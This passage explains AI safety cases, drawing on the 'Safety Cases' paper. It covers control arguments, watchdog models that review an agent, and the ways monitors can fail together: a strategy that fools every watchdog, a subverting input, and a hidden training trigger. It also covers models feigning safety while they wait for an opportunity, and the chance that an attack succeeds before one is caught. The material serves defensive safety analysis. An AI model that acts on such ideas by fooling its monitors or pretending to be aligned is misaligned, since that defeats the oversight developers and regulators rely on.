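A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed how AI developers could write one for catastrophic risks. It separated *control* arguments, which rely on restrictions around the model, from *trustworthiness* arguments, which rely on the model behaving well. A control argument assumes that any model the developer can't vouch for will use its best strategy for causing harm. Under that assumption,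 an instruction to such a model can't be counted as a safeguard, just as LOPA doesn't count the operator who made the mistake.

To argue that a group of models is trustworthy, they considered an agent whose actions several watchdog models review. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Measure how often each model misbehaves by itself, and show that unrelated lapses will rarely coincide.
2. Keep the conditions of use close to the test conditions, and list everything that could make the models fail at the same moment. Their list includes similar training data, a strategy that fools every watchdog, an input that subverts all the models, and a hidden trigger planted in training.
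3. Rule out each cause, for example by training the watchdogs on different data.
4. Show that the models aren't pretending to be safe while they wait for an opportunity.

Clymer and colleagues rated such arguments as only moderately strong, because nobody can be sure that the list is complete. They were particularly doubtful about the agent and the models that monitor it, because these receive many of the same inputs. Anthropic's later decision to withhold tool results from its judge addresses this weakness.

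They also considered what happens when developers respond to failed attempts. If the developer shuts everything down after catching one attempt, the danger is that an attempt succeeds first:

P(an attempt succeeds first) = P(success) ÷ (P(success) + P(caught))

If 2% of attempts succeed and the developer catches the other 98%, the risk is 2%, however persistent the agent is. If the developer catches only 18% and the remaining 80% fail unnoticed, the risk rises to 10%. The formula treats the attempts as independent, but an agent may learn from failures that nobody catches, so the paper suggests letting it practice before measuring its success rate.

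One of the steps now looks harder. In 2024 the paper predicted that developers could easily verify whether training the watchdogs on different data had made their mistakes unrelated. Two years later, Yang found that using judges from different companies barely reduced the overlap in their mistakes. Yang also could not establish independence even between a rule layer and a judge.

The proposal's requirement that developers justify their assumptions about the setting before they argue about the model has held up better. Anthropic's belief that its test network was sealed was one such assumption. The proposal also recommends that outside experts write a *risk case*, arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's own case. For the database in the running example, those experts might start by searching the agent's files for stray access tokens.
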